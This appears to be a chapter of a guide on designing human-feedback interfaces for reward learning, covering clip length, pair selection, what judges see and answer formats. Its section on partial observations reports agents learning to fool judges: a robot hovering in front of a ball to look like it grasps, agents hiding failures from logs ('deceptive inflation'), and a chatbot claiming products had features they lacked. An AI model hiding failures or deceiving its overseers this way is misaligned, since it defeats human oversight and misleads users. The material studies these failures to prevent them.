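A builder can copy this method with a small trial. In a made-up example, judges take an average of 4 seconds to answer about half-second and one-second clips, 5 seconds for two-second clips, 9 for four-second clips and 17 for eight-second clips. From two seconds on, each extra second of clip adds two seconds to the answer. With shorter clips, the judges spend most of their time working out what they are looking at. Two seconds is therefore a sensible starting length, provided that a clip that long usually shows what makes one attempt better than another.

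In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to rate clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to keep hopping forward. They found that 50 steps was too short to judge the behaviour properly, so they allowed up to 200. They stopped there because much longer clips tend to be harder for reward-learning methods. In a second task, a robot arm reached for a target, and each clip showed the whole 50-step run. Participants could replay a clip as often as they liked, or skip it if they were unsure.

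Six people rated the hopping clips. Robots trained on their ratings reached an average score of 1,410 with the paper's new learning method and 724 with an older one, so the clips held usable information. The study doesn't show whether clips of 100 or 400 steps would have been better. It had only eight participants across both tasks, and seven of them had a background in computing. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of the field's work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

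The length of their clips was also a clue to the robot's performance, one that the 2017 researchers had deliberately hidden from their agents. A run stopped when the robot fell, so the worst clips were often the shortest. Participants may not have minded, since falling is bad anyway, but a judge in a hurry could do fairly well by looking only at a clip's length.

The same number of steps can last different amounts of time in different simulators. In the 2017 robot tasks, a 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task. A builder who takes a clip length from a paper should convert it to seconds and check it against the pace of the new task.

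### Choosing which pairs to show

An agent changes as it learns, so clips collected at the start soon stop resembling its behaviour. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons on clips of an untrained agent and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the agents did poorly, and some Pong agents fell into the endless rallies described earlier.

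"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a way to pick the most useful pairs. The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the judges' answers, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed judges the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to choose pairs by estimating how much the judge's answer to each was likely to improve the reward model.

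Unlike the program that answered in this ablation, people find some pairs difficult, and the pairs a reward model is uncertain about may be hard for them too. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how close a pair can be before people struggle to judge it. Five people watched pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot, with a reference video at the top of the screen. They chose which robot in the pair was closer to the reference in body height and tilt, or answered "can't decide". Each person judged the same 105 pairs, taking about 7 seconds per answer.

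The researchers measured the difficulty of a pair by how much one robot's total error exceeded the other's. In a pair, one robot might stand level but 16 cm too tall, while the other has the right height but tilts by 8 degrees. Both errors come to 0.28 on the study's scale, so the difference is zero and a judge has no good reason to prefer either robot, even though they look nothing alike. Replacing one of them with a robot that matches the reference raises the difference to 0.28 and makes the choice much easier. A program that only looks for clips that differ from each other would not distinguish the hard pair from the easy one.

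People answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time on the closest pairs, but never when the difference exceeded 0.4. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and always right when the difference exceeded 0.3. These results come from five people and two easily visible features, which is a narrow basis for a general threshold, but the method is easy enough to repeat for a new task.

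DAPPER, a system built around this idea, deals with close pairs in two ways. First, it trains a new agent from scratch after each round of ten questions and pairs its clips with those of earlier agents. Most systems instead keep improving one agent, so its recent clips tend to look alike. Second, DAPPER uses a second model that learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could judge a given pair. The system uses these predictions to choose pairs and as part of the agent's reward, so each new agent learns behaviour that judges can tell apart from that of earlier agents.

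Kadokawa and colleagues estimated that this reduced the number of questions to about a tenth of what earlier methods needed. The answers came from a simulated judge with a fixed threshold, because people could not have labelled so many pairs. Part of the gain came from the more varied behaviour of DAPPER's separately trained agents rather than from ease of judging, since DAPPER beat the standard method even when the simulated judge could tell every pair apart. Training each new agent took 12 to 13 minutes of computing, although the whole process finished in about half the time of the fastest standard version.

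DAPPER's pairs were also easier for an automated judge to compare. When OpenAI's GPT-5 model compared frames from the videos, it failed to reach a verdict on 24% of DAPPER's pairs and was right on 85% of the rest. With the standard method's pairs, it failed to reach a verdict on 47% and was right on 62% of the rest.

When the researchers made the system favour easy pairs very strongly, learning became less efficient because the judge kept seeing the same kinds of obvious difference. A reward model trained only on comparisons of walking robots with fallen ones won't learn which of two walks is better. Easy pairs are useful at the start, when the model has learned little, but some later pairs have to be harder.

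### Helping judges compare whole runs

For some tasks, a judge needs to see the whole run rather than a short clip. A robot arm that picks up a can, carries it and puts it down, for example, might knock over another can at any point. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of such runs, then interviewed them. Participants had trouble deciding what to care about, because they didn't yet know what the robot might do. One thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, until he saw it knock a can over and pick it up anyway. Participants also missed details, such as a light collision between the can and the table, and got bored, with one calling the work "incredibly tedious".

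In response, the researchers designed FARPLS, a labelling system that starts with pairs that differ greatly, so that judges see the range of behaviour before they settle on their criteria. Buttons under the videos jump to key points, such as collisions and the moment of pick-up, and replay them in both runs where possible. Small charts show how each run compares with all the others on its most unusual feature, such as path length. The system occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then suggests a break if the judge's answer has changed or offers praise if it hasn't.

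The researchers tested FARPLS with 42 people, divided into two equal groups. One group used FARPLS. The other saw pairs of runs from the same pool in random order, each pair shown as two plain videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| | Plain videos | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total judging time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
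| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in answers (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. The improvement in consistency is one more matching answer in ten. As a rough guide, if every answer had the same independent chance of being a slip, about 12% of answers would be slips at 79% agreement, and about 6% at 89%.

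The FARPLS group made half as many slips but took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. In the time that group spent on 115 answers, the other group could have given about 160. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model, so it is still unknown whether fewer but steadier answers train a better robot.

Consistent judgements can also be wrong. A judge who always prefers the shorter path is consistent, even if that path passes dangerously close to the edge of the table. FARPLS highlighted certain features, which may have made people more consistent partly by giving them its designers' criteria. The study can't separate this effect from those of the pair order, replay buttons and reminders, because the FARPLS group had all of them at once.

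The interviews give a better reason to point out differences. Of the 21 people who saw plain videos, 18 said they had not considered how much power the robot used, 14 had overlooked the force of its contacts, and 8 had overlooked the angle between its gripper and the can. Nobody had overlooked collisions. Power and force can't be seen in a video, so no choice of clip would have helped. A video can also fail to show whether a robot hand is holding an object or only seems to be. The gripper's angle was visible, and a replay button or a chart may be enough for features like that.

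### Showing judges the true score

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, gave their judges a much stronger hint by displaying above each clip the total true reward the robot had earned in it. Their method starts with a rough reward, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object, and learns a correction to it from people's comparisons. In one test, five volunteers made 400 comparisons of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip showed 50 steps of a 500-step run. The researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties and meant the displayed reward as a tiebreaker.

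The obvious objection is that the number steers the judge. Someone who can't see a difference between two clips has good reason to pick the one with the higher number, and the answer then comes from the reward function. A builder who needs human feedback has no such number to show, so the test may make judging look easier than it would be in practice.

Cao and colleagues replied that people didn't simply follow the score. They gave an example in which the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy, and reported that most volunteers preferred the other clip in comparisons of this kind. This is good evidence that people can overrule the score when they see a clear difference. But a tiebreaker matters most when people see no clear difference, and the researchers reported no group that judged without the score. Their agents did learn faster than those trained with PEBBLE, an established method that also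 relied on people's comparisons. The displayed score doesn't obviously explain that gap, but we don't know how well either method would have done if judges hadn't seen it.

A builder who tries this should hide the number from half of the judges and compare the two groups' answers on the same pairs. If the groups differ mainly on close pairs, the judges who see the number are probably using it to decide those pairs. For training, it would usually be safer to let judges say they can't tell and to discard the pairs they can't judge, as the 2017 researchers did.

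### Signs of a bad choice

Frequent ties usually mean that both clips show the same thing. The agent may be failing in the same way every time, as in the 2021 Minecraft competition, or the clips may be too short for anything to happen. Some ties are harmless, and a reward model can learn from them that two situations are about equally good. The 2017 instructions warned judges to expect many ties in a balancing task, where the pendulum had often fallen in both clips. If most answers are ties, the builder should draw clips from different stages of training or from separately trained agents.

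"Can't tell" suggests that the judge lacked information. In the same balancing task, judges were to use it when the pendulum was off the side of the screen. A wider view would have helped there, but a longer clip might not have. In a game like Qbert, where the judge may not know what happened just before the clip, a longer clip is the first thing to try. Judges therefore need separate buttons for "can't tell" and for equally good clips. Kadokawa and colleagues' "can't decide" covered both equally good and hard-to-rank pairs. That was enough for their purpose, but a builder couldn't use it to decide which of these repairs to make.

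Slow answers are harder to interpret, because they may come from long clips, closely matched pairs or a judge taking a break. Comparing the median time for each clip length and each type of pair helps separate these causes. If short clips take as long to judge as clips twice their length, they are probably too short. If only certain pairs are slow, the builder should watch a few of them before changing anything.

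These signs only appear if the interface allows them. Cao and colleagues' volunteers were told to avoid ties, so poorly chosen pairs would have produced guesses instead. Asking judges how well they are doing does not replace these signs. In the FARPLS study, both groups gave almost the same middling answer when asked whether they might be overlooking important details.

Fast, confident answers can also be a sign that the pairs are too easy. If the reward model correctly predicts nearly every answer before the judge gives it, the builder is paying for answers that add little new information.

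## Making the relevant facts visible to the judge

Even when clips are the right length and well paired, a judge may not be able to see the fact that matters. In an early case, researchers used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

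In a flat image, a robot's hand in front of a ball can look the same as a hand around it. Judges who wanted to reward grasping therefore rewarded both, and the reward model learned to score both highly. Hovering in front of a ball is presumably easier to learn than holding one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the judges approve of, so the robot didn't need to intend to fool them.

To address this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped judges estimate depth and see whether the hand had reached the object. OpenAI gave no figures for how often judges were fooled before or after the change, so the case shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

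### What the judge is really scoring

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when judges see only part of a run. In their model, a run has a full history, *s*, which includes everything that happened. The judge sees only an observation, *o*, such as a video or a log, and several histories can produce the same observation. The judge therefore forms a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind the observation. The judge's score is the average true value, G, of those histories, weighted by the belief:

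score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A judge who sees the hand overlapping the ball, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding it, scores the run 0.8 whether or not the hand is holding the ball.

When the judge compares two runs, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these scores instead of the true values. An ordinary reward model treats the judge's answers as if the judge had seen everything, so it learns how good each run looks. The agent then learns to make its runs look as good as possible.

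Lang and colleagues measure the resulting mistakes with two quantities:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

For any single run, the overestimation error, the underestimation error, or both are zero. Across all of an agent's runs, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the gap between how good the agent looks and how good it is.

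### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults, both by comparing an agent with a reference agent. In their main result, the reference is the truly best agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to judges than the reference agent does and they overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if judges underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference agent, but its true value is lower.

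They proved that if training on partial observations favours an agent that isn't truly best, and the truly best agent isn't among those that training favours, the favoured agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The favoured agent looks better than the best one but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best agent's. This can only happen if judges overestimate the favoured agent more than the best one (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

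In one of their examples, an agent installs a driver and can then try to install a second program, which may fail. The agent's total score is 1 if it stops after the driver, 11 if the second installation succeeds, −4 if it fails and the failure appears in the log, and −5 if it fails and the agent hides the failure from the log. A log that shows only the driver installation could therefore mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure.

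If the judge suspects a hidden failure with probability *h*, the judge values that quiet log at 1 − 6*h*, which is more than −4 whenever *h* is below 5/6. Even a judge who thinks a quiet log hides a failure four times out of five will therefore prefer it to a log with an error message. The agent learns to hide its failures, a behaviour called deceptive inflation.

A judge's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success. Trying it openly is worth −2.5 points on average, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and take its 1 point. But to a judge who is 90% sure that quiet logs hide failures, stopping looks worth −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the judge can see what happened, and it loses 3.5 points on average. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare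 to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same display, that the judge chooses according to the formula, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the agent that looks best. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real judges don't calculate expected values over complete histories. They consider their assumptions about the judge optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also doesn't show how large either fault is, and either could be trivial in a particular system.

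### An example with clean logs

In a constructed example, two agents do the same office task, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. The first agent succeeds 50% of the time and leaves a clean log whether it succeeds or fails. The second succeeds 60% of the time, leaving the same clean log when it succeeds and reporting the failure when it doesn't. Judges believe a clean log means a 90% chance of success, and they believe reported failures.

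| Average per run | Agent with clean logs | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Apparent value | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Overestimation error | 0.45 | 0 |
| Underestimation error | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The worse agent looks much better. In pairwise comparisons, it would win about 70% of the time. Six pairs in ten would show two clean logs, which judges could only split evenly, and in the other four the honest agent would have reported a failure. Relative to the honest agent, this is deceptive inflation. (It also just meets the definition of overjustification, but only because the first agent has fewer successes for judges to underrate.)

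Telling judges to be more sceptical doesn't solve this. If they correctly believed that half of the first agent's clean logs were successes, and applied that figure to every clean log, the apparent values would be 0.50 and 0.30, and the honest agent would still lose because judges would doubt its real successes too. Judges would need to know which agent produced each log and how often that agent hid its failures. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true values match for a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves, but a judge who knew that much would have little need to watch the agent. A display that showed whether each task had succeeded would give the right values, 0.50 and 0.60, without that knowledge.

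### Correcting for the judge's belief

If a developer can't improve the display, they could try to correct for what it leaves out. For example, if the developer knows that judges who saw the robot hand in front of the ball believed it was holding the ball, the developer can treat their approval as approval of grasping. The reward model then need not reward hovering.

Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four small simulated cases, with an artificial judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best agent, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three cases. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the judge's answers in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best agent.

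The correction clearly worked in two cases, which involved different judges on the same task. In that task, the log showed nothing when an installation succeeded. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to skip the installation when the judge was 90% confident that no output meant success. When the judge was only 10% confident, the agent learned to print a long report that the judge didn't want to read.

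Inferring values from the judge's answers can fail because different sets of values can produce the same answers. In the driver example, a successful second installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off its error messages. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely. If both are worth 11, the judge will give the same answers as if the installation were worth 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off, since both pairs average 11. More comparisons can't separate the two pairs, and an agent trained on the second would have a strong reason to switch off error messages. Lang and colleagues call the set of these undetectable differences the ambiguity. They proved that the judge's answers identify the true values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices, only when there is no ambiguity. In that case, small errors in the developer's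 picture of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

In the task with the silent log, a quiet success and a skipped installation looked identical, but the value of each could still be determined without ambiguity. This was possible because the model assumes that each state the agent passes through has its own value and that these values add up over a run.

Nobody can write down a real judge's probability for every possible history. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how firmly the judge thinks the ball was grasped. The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to distinguish every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to estimate these beliefs, but their work is purely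 theoretical. For now, showing judges the missing fact, where possible, is better than trying to infer what they assumed about it.

### Finding what is missing

A builder can find what the display omits by looking for a success and a failure that look the same to the judge. In the earlier example of a duplicate order, cancelling the right order and cancelling the wrong one both end with the words "order cancelled". The builder then needs to add details that differ between the two, such as the supplier and delivery address of the cancelled order. This is usually much less information than the full record of the run.

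Designers should choose what to add to the interface based on the kind of fact the judge is missing. Another camera can help when objects block the view, but it can't show whether a file was saved.

### Adding a second camera

The best recent figures on extra cameras come from automated judges. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports a test on 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desktop, with equal numbers of successes, partial successes and failures. The same kind of reward model judged 83.9% of the recordings correctly from one camera and 92.8% from several, a difference of 16 recordings. The researchers attributed the gain to moments when something blocked one camera but not another. The gain might differ for people, since they may be better at guessing what is behind an object and have to divide their attention between videos.

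A second view is easy to produce in simulation, but on a real robot it requires installing and synchronising another camera. In both cases, the judge has more to watch. *RoboJev* (2026), which describes another automated judge, limits the extra material by using ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and only the last frame from each of the others. A similar layout would suit human judges when the result is still visible at the end, but it would miss a collision halfway through that only a side camera recorded.

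More cameras may not help when success depends on contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automated judges on 2,197 robot attempts. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, but no judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where parts had to fit together. The panel didn't include the newest models, which may do better. The researchers also examined one judge's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, much like the judges in the example who trusted clean logs.

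Navasardyan and colleagues also tried enlarging the part of the picture that decided the outcome. This raised the best judge's average by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. For human judges, showing the close-up beside the full picture would be safer than showing it alone. For a component that must click into place, a force reading might be more useful than either image. Four of the benchmark's sources recorded force or sound, but the tests used only images and the instruction.

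### Checking the final state

For computer tasks, the display can show what the agent produced or changed, such as a saved file or an edited record. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an automated judge that compares the state of the computer before and after a run and must cite screenshots and actions as evidence for each requirement. Its verdicts agreed with people's 93% of the time, though this figure is for the whole system, not the comparison alone.

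Xue and colleagues warn that the final state alone often can't show whether an agent completed its task. If the instruction was to ask for approval before sending an invoice, the sent invoice looks the same with or without the approval. Matching screenshots can also be misleading. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies how agents restore a computer to an earlier state. Its guidelines tell human judges to mark a restoration as failed if the original task could no longer continue correctly, however similar the screens look.

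The main difficulty is giving judges access to the facts. Some results exist only inside an open application, so the system in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) inspects the computer while it is still running, using fresh screenshots and read-only commands. A builder who wants people to inspect it this way has to keep the machine running until a judge is free, or save a copy that can be restarted. Someone also has to decide beforehand which files and records to show.

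If the builder can check only some runs, what happens to the rest can change which agent scores higher. In the example with clean logs, if judges used the final state for some runs and the log for the others, the agent with clean logs would keep the higher average until the checks covered about 78% of runs. Checking a random tenth and discarding the other runs would give the right averages, but it would take many runs to measure a difference of ten percentage points reliably.

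Some outcomes appear only after the judge would normally have answered. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing the judge such outcomes before asking for feedback, using a shopping chatbot instead of an agent. They trained one version on feedback given straight after each conversation, and another on feedback given after a simulation had shown the result of the customer's decision. An AI model played the judge in training, but 200 people tried the finished chatbots and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product they had bought met their requirements.

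| Average result | Immediate feedback | Feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good before people knew the outcome, but the first had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. This is good evidence that showing people outcomes can change what training produces, as well as how they rate the result. However, the outcomes were simple, since a product either had the required feature or didn't. Simulating the consequences of reorganising a filing system would be much harder, and waiting for the real ones could take months.

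### Showing side effects

An agent can finish its task but also damage something that the judge had no reason to inspect. A list of everything that changed can reveal the damage, but it may be too long to read.

Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rasoi*, tried a visual summary of coding agents' changes. After each change, their tool draws a map of the program's main parts and marks what the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects. It helped them see whether a change had stayed within the request and notice parts the agent had unexpectedly restructured. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how many such changes the developers would have found with their usual tools.

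Sahni and colleagues kept the map readable by showing only the main modules and the explicit connections between them, and let developers open a part to see more. A harmful change too small to appear at the top level is therefore easy to miss. Their findings also suggest that the map should appear only when a developer is evaluating a change.

Grouping changes by their cause is another way to shorten the list. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first gave eight people a tool that highlighted every cell an agent had changed. Four of them complained that the highlights hid the calculation behind the new values, and clicking through a large range of cells was impractical. If an agent fills 500 cells with the same formula, a judge can check that formula and its range much faster than 500 highlighted numbers. But groups can also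 be too large. People found very small steps verbose, but steps that combined too many operations were hard to check. The researchers' later version pauses only when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps.

### Letting the judge explore the result

Some faults appear only when somebody uses what the agent made. In *Cookie-Bench* (2026), an automated judge assessed web pages from their code and one screenshot. On simulations, it agreed with people 73.4% of the time about appearance but only 46.7% about whether the page worked. A physics simulation can look finished in a screenshot even if nothing moves when a user clicks on it.

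In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) let automated judges use the finished applications. On 6,858 pairs of websites, one judge's agreement with users' preferences was 65.6% when it saw only the code, 67.6% when it also had a screenshot, and 69.1% when an agent had also tried out each site. Most of the improvement came from the screenshot. A second judge, based on a different model, did not clearly benefit from the screenshot or the agent's trial.

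Using the application also raised accuracy modestly, from 77.0% to 81.6%, on a separate test of whether particular features of games worked. Most of those features were broken, so a judge who always answered "broken" would have been right 78% of the time.

The amount of computation needed depends on how the exploration works. In Chi and colleagues' most thorough method, a model chooses each of 30 actions after seeing the result of the previous one. Planning all the actions at once takes less computation, but the plan can't adapt to unexpected results. Random clicking needs no model and still helped somewhat, though it works poorly for games, which often have no obvious buttons to press.

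People can explore more sensibly than a random clicker, but their time is expensive. The preference data included only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. Judges who explore freely may also disagree because they tried different things. A builder can reduce this disagreement by giving every judge the same three or four actions to try before exploring freely, and a fresh copy so that nobody inherits another judge's changes.

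### Avoiding overload

Each of these additions takes time to read, and a judge may overlook the important one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A fuller display guarantees only that the judge has the information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people missed hidden faults in an agent's work even though they could have obtained the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small errors in wordy step-by-step records.

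It is therefore better to show by default only the facts that distinguish the most likely failures from successes, and to keep everything else one click away. For the duplicate order, the judge might see the cancelled order beside the remaining one, with a note that no other orders changed. The judge could open the e-mails and the full list of steps if needed.

The default view may need to show different facts as the agent learns. For example, white lines that show depth stop a robot from earning approval by hovering in front of a ball, but it can still earn approval by touching the ball without gripping it. After each round of training, the builder should inspect the full records of a few of the runs that judges scored highest, looking for failures that look like successes in the display.

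## Choosing how the judge answers

Once judges can see what matters, the builder has to decide what kind of answer to ask for. Two judges with the same opinion of a run would leave different records if one rated it and the other corrected it.

Suppose a robot has a minute to set one place at a table. It lays the plate at 10 seconds and the fork at 20, and picks up a plastic cup at 30. It turns too quickly and drops the cup at 35 seconds, picks it up off the floor at 45 and stands it beside the plate at 55. The finished table looks right, but the cup is no longer clean enough to drink from.

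| Form | The judge's answer | What the learning algorithm receives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Prefers another run, which dropped nothing but forgot the fork | The other run beats this one | The reason, the margin, and whether either run was acceptable |
| Rating | 6 out of 10 | One number for the run | Which part lost the marks |
| Named attributes | Completeness 5, care 2, speed 3 | Three numbers | When the robot was careless |
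| Timeline marks | A negative mark at the drop, positive marks at the other steps | Times and signs | How serious the drop was |
| Highlighted objects | Brushes over the cup | A region of the image | Whether the robot handled the cup well |
| Correction | "Turn slowly" at 33 seconds | A better action for one situation | How good the rest of the run was |
| Demonstration | Steers the robot through the task | A full sequence of actions | What the robot itself did wrong |
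| Live disapproval | Presses a key just after the drop | A penalty at about 36 seconds | Which action caused the drop |

### How much one answer can carry

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A comparison requires the judge to watch two clips and carries at most 1 bit, or 1.6 bits if the judge can also declare a tie. A rating from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits about one clip. A correction that picks one of eight possible actions carries up to 3 bits. A timeline mark that picks one second of a five-minute recording carries about 8 bits, plus one more for whether the mark is positive or negative. A demonstration can contain hundreds of choices.

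In practice, an answer carries less information than its format allows, because people give some answers much more often than others. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated a chatbot's responses from 1 to 7. About 80% scored above 4, and many got a 7, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

Answers can also be wrong, and some forms invite more errors than others. *RLHF-Blender* uses a standard formula for this, in which each possible answer has a value and β measures how reliably people choose the best one:

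P(answer) = exp(β × value of answer) / sum of exp(β × value) over all possible answers

For a comparison with β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Judges pick the better clip more often when β is higher, and choose at random when β is 0. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes that a developer can estimate β for each form of feedback by first asking people about runs whose true reward is known. A form that carries many bits in theory may be less useful than a simple one that people use reliably.

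### Comparing clips

A comparison needs very few controls. Cao and colleagues had their volunteers choose a clip with the left or right arrow key and mark a tie with the space bar. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that much of the popularity of comparisons comes from the assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores.

Comparisons do seem to produce more agreement than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, with each expert judging the 50 paintings in one category. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). Rankings from comparisons scored 0.795, and those from ratings scored 0.697. Comparisons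 produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

Each expert gave 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings, though Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they used equal numbers of judgements. The five-point scale may still explain part of the advantage, since five grades can't put 50 paintings in order without many ties. Paintings are also easier to compare than agent runs, because a judge can look back and forth between them.

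The researchers also used ratings to anchor the scores they derived from comparisons, since those scores have no natural zero. As anchors, they chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two methods of converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 then differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. A builder who wants to know whether the table-setting robot is good enough to sell, and not just better than last month's version, could collect a few ratings to anchor its comparison scores.

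A slider between the two clips lets judges show how strongly they prefer one. In user studies with 18 and 14 participants, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found that a reward function learned from slider answers predicted new answers better than one learned from choices. But one judge's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so a slider brings back some of the inconsistency between judges that plain comparisons avoid.

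Judges can also compare whole groups of clips. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) arranged a simulated robot's clips in a circular tree, with similar behaviour on neighbouring branches. The user picks two groups and says which is closer to the behaviour they want. Ten expert users recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than by comparing single pairs, and the robots trained on those preferences were better in 7 of 10 sessions. However, the users rated single pairs easier to use, and non-experts might find the tree harder than these users did.

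The extra preferences are not all independent judgements. An earlier tool that Kompatscher and colleagues describe paired every clip in one group with every clip in the other, so groups of four and five clips gave 20 comparisons. One misplaced clip could make as many as five of those comparisons wrong.

### Rating one clip at a time

With ratings, the judge watches one clip and chooses a number, often with a slider. Bansal and colleagues converted each rating to a value between 0 and 1 and trained a reward model to reduce

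penalty = (predicted score − rating)²

On a seven-point scale, a rating of 5 becomes 0.67, so a prediction of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.028. This conversion treats ratings as measurements that mean the same thing to everyone, but they usually don't. A judge who has just watched ten robots miss the table may give the dropped-cup run an 8, then see better runs and give a similar one a 5 an hour later. Metz and colleagues add that people tend to give more positive ratings than negative ones.

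Noise in the ratings doesn't always ruin the training. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, but robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ones. To detect drift, a builder can show each judge the same few reference clips at intervals and check whether the ratings change.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

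A person who rates response A above response B should also prefer A in a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. The figure was 59.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the ratings and comparisons.

Much of the 58% disagreement between the two forms may be ordinary noise on close pairs. There were three possible verdicts, since two responses could also be equal, and a tie in one form counted as a disagreement with a choice in the other. If each verdict were equally common, unrelated answers would disagree about 67% of the time. People also often disagreed with each other when they used the same form. One person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side declared a tie. Bansal and colleagues also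 found that people saw the responses in inconsistent pairs as closer in quality.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from the answer format itself. In one case, people rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two together. The format also affected which system appeared better. When people compared responses, a system trained on comparisons beat the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points, and one trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated responses instead, the system trained on comparisons led the chatbot by 4 points and the one trained on ratings led it by 5.

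The percentages come from short text answers by a weak 2023 chatbot, so they may not carry over to agents. But a builder who trains and evaluates with only one form of feedback can't tell how much of an improvement depends on that form. Collecting the other form on a small sample would help.

### Scores for named attributes

Separate scores show what a judge liked and disliked. The learning algorithm can train a reward model for each attribute, but somebody has to decide how to combine their outputs. The robot's scores of 5, 2 and 3 average 3.3, or 3.0 if care counts double. Adding the scores fails when attributes interact. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it is startling.

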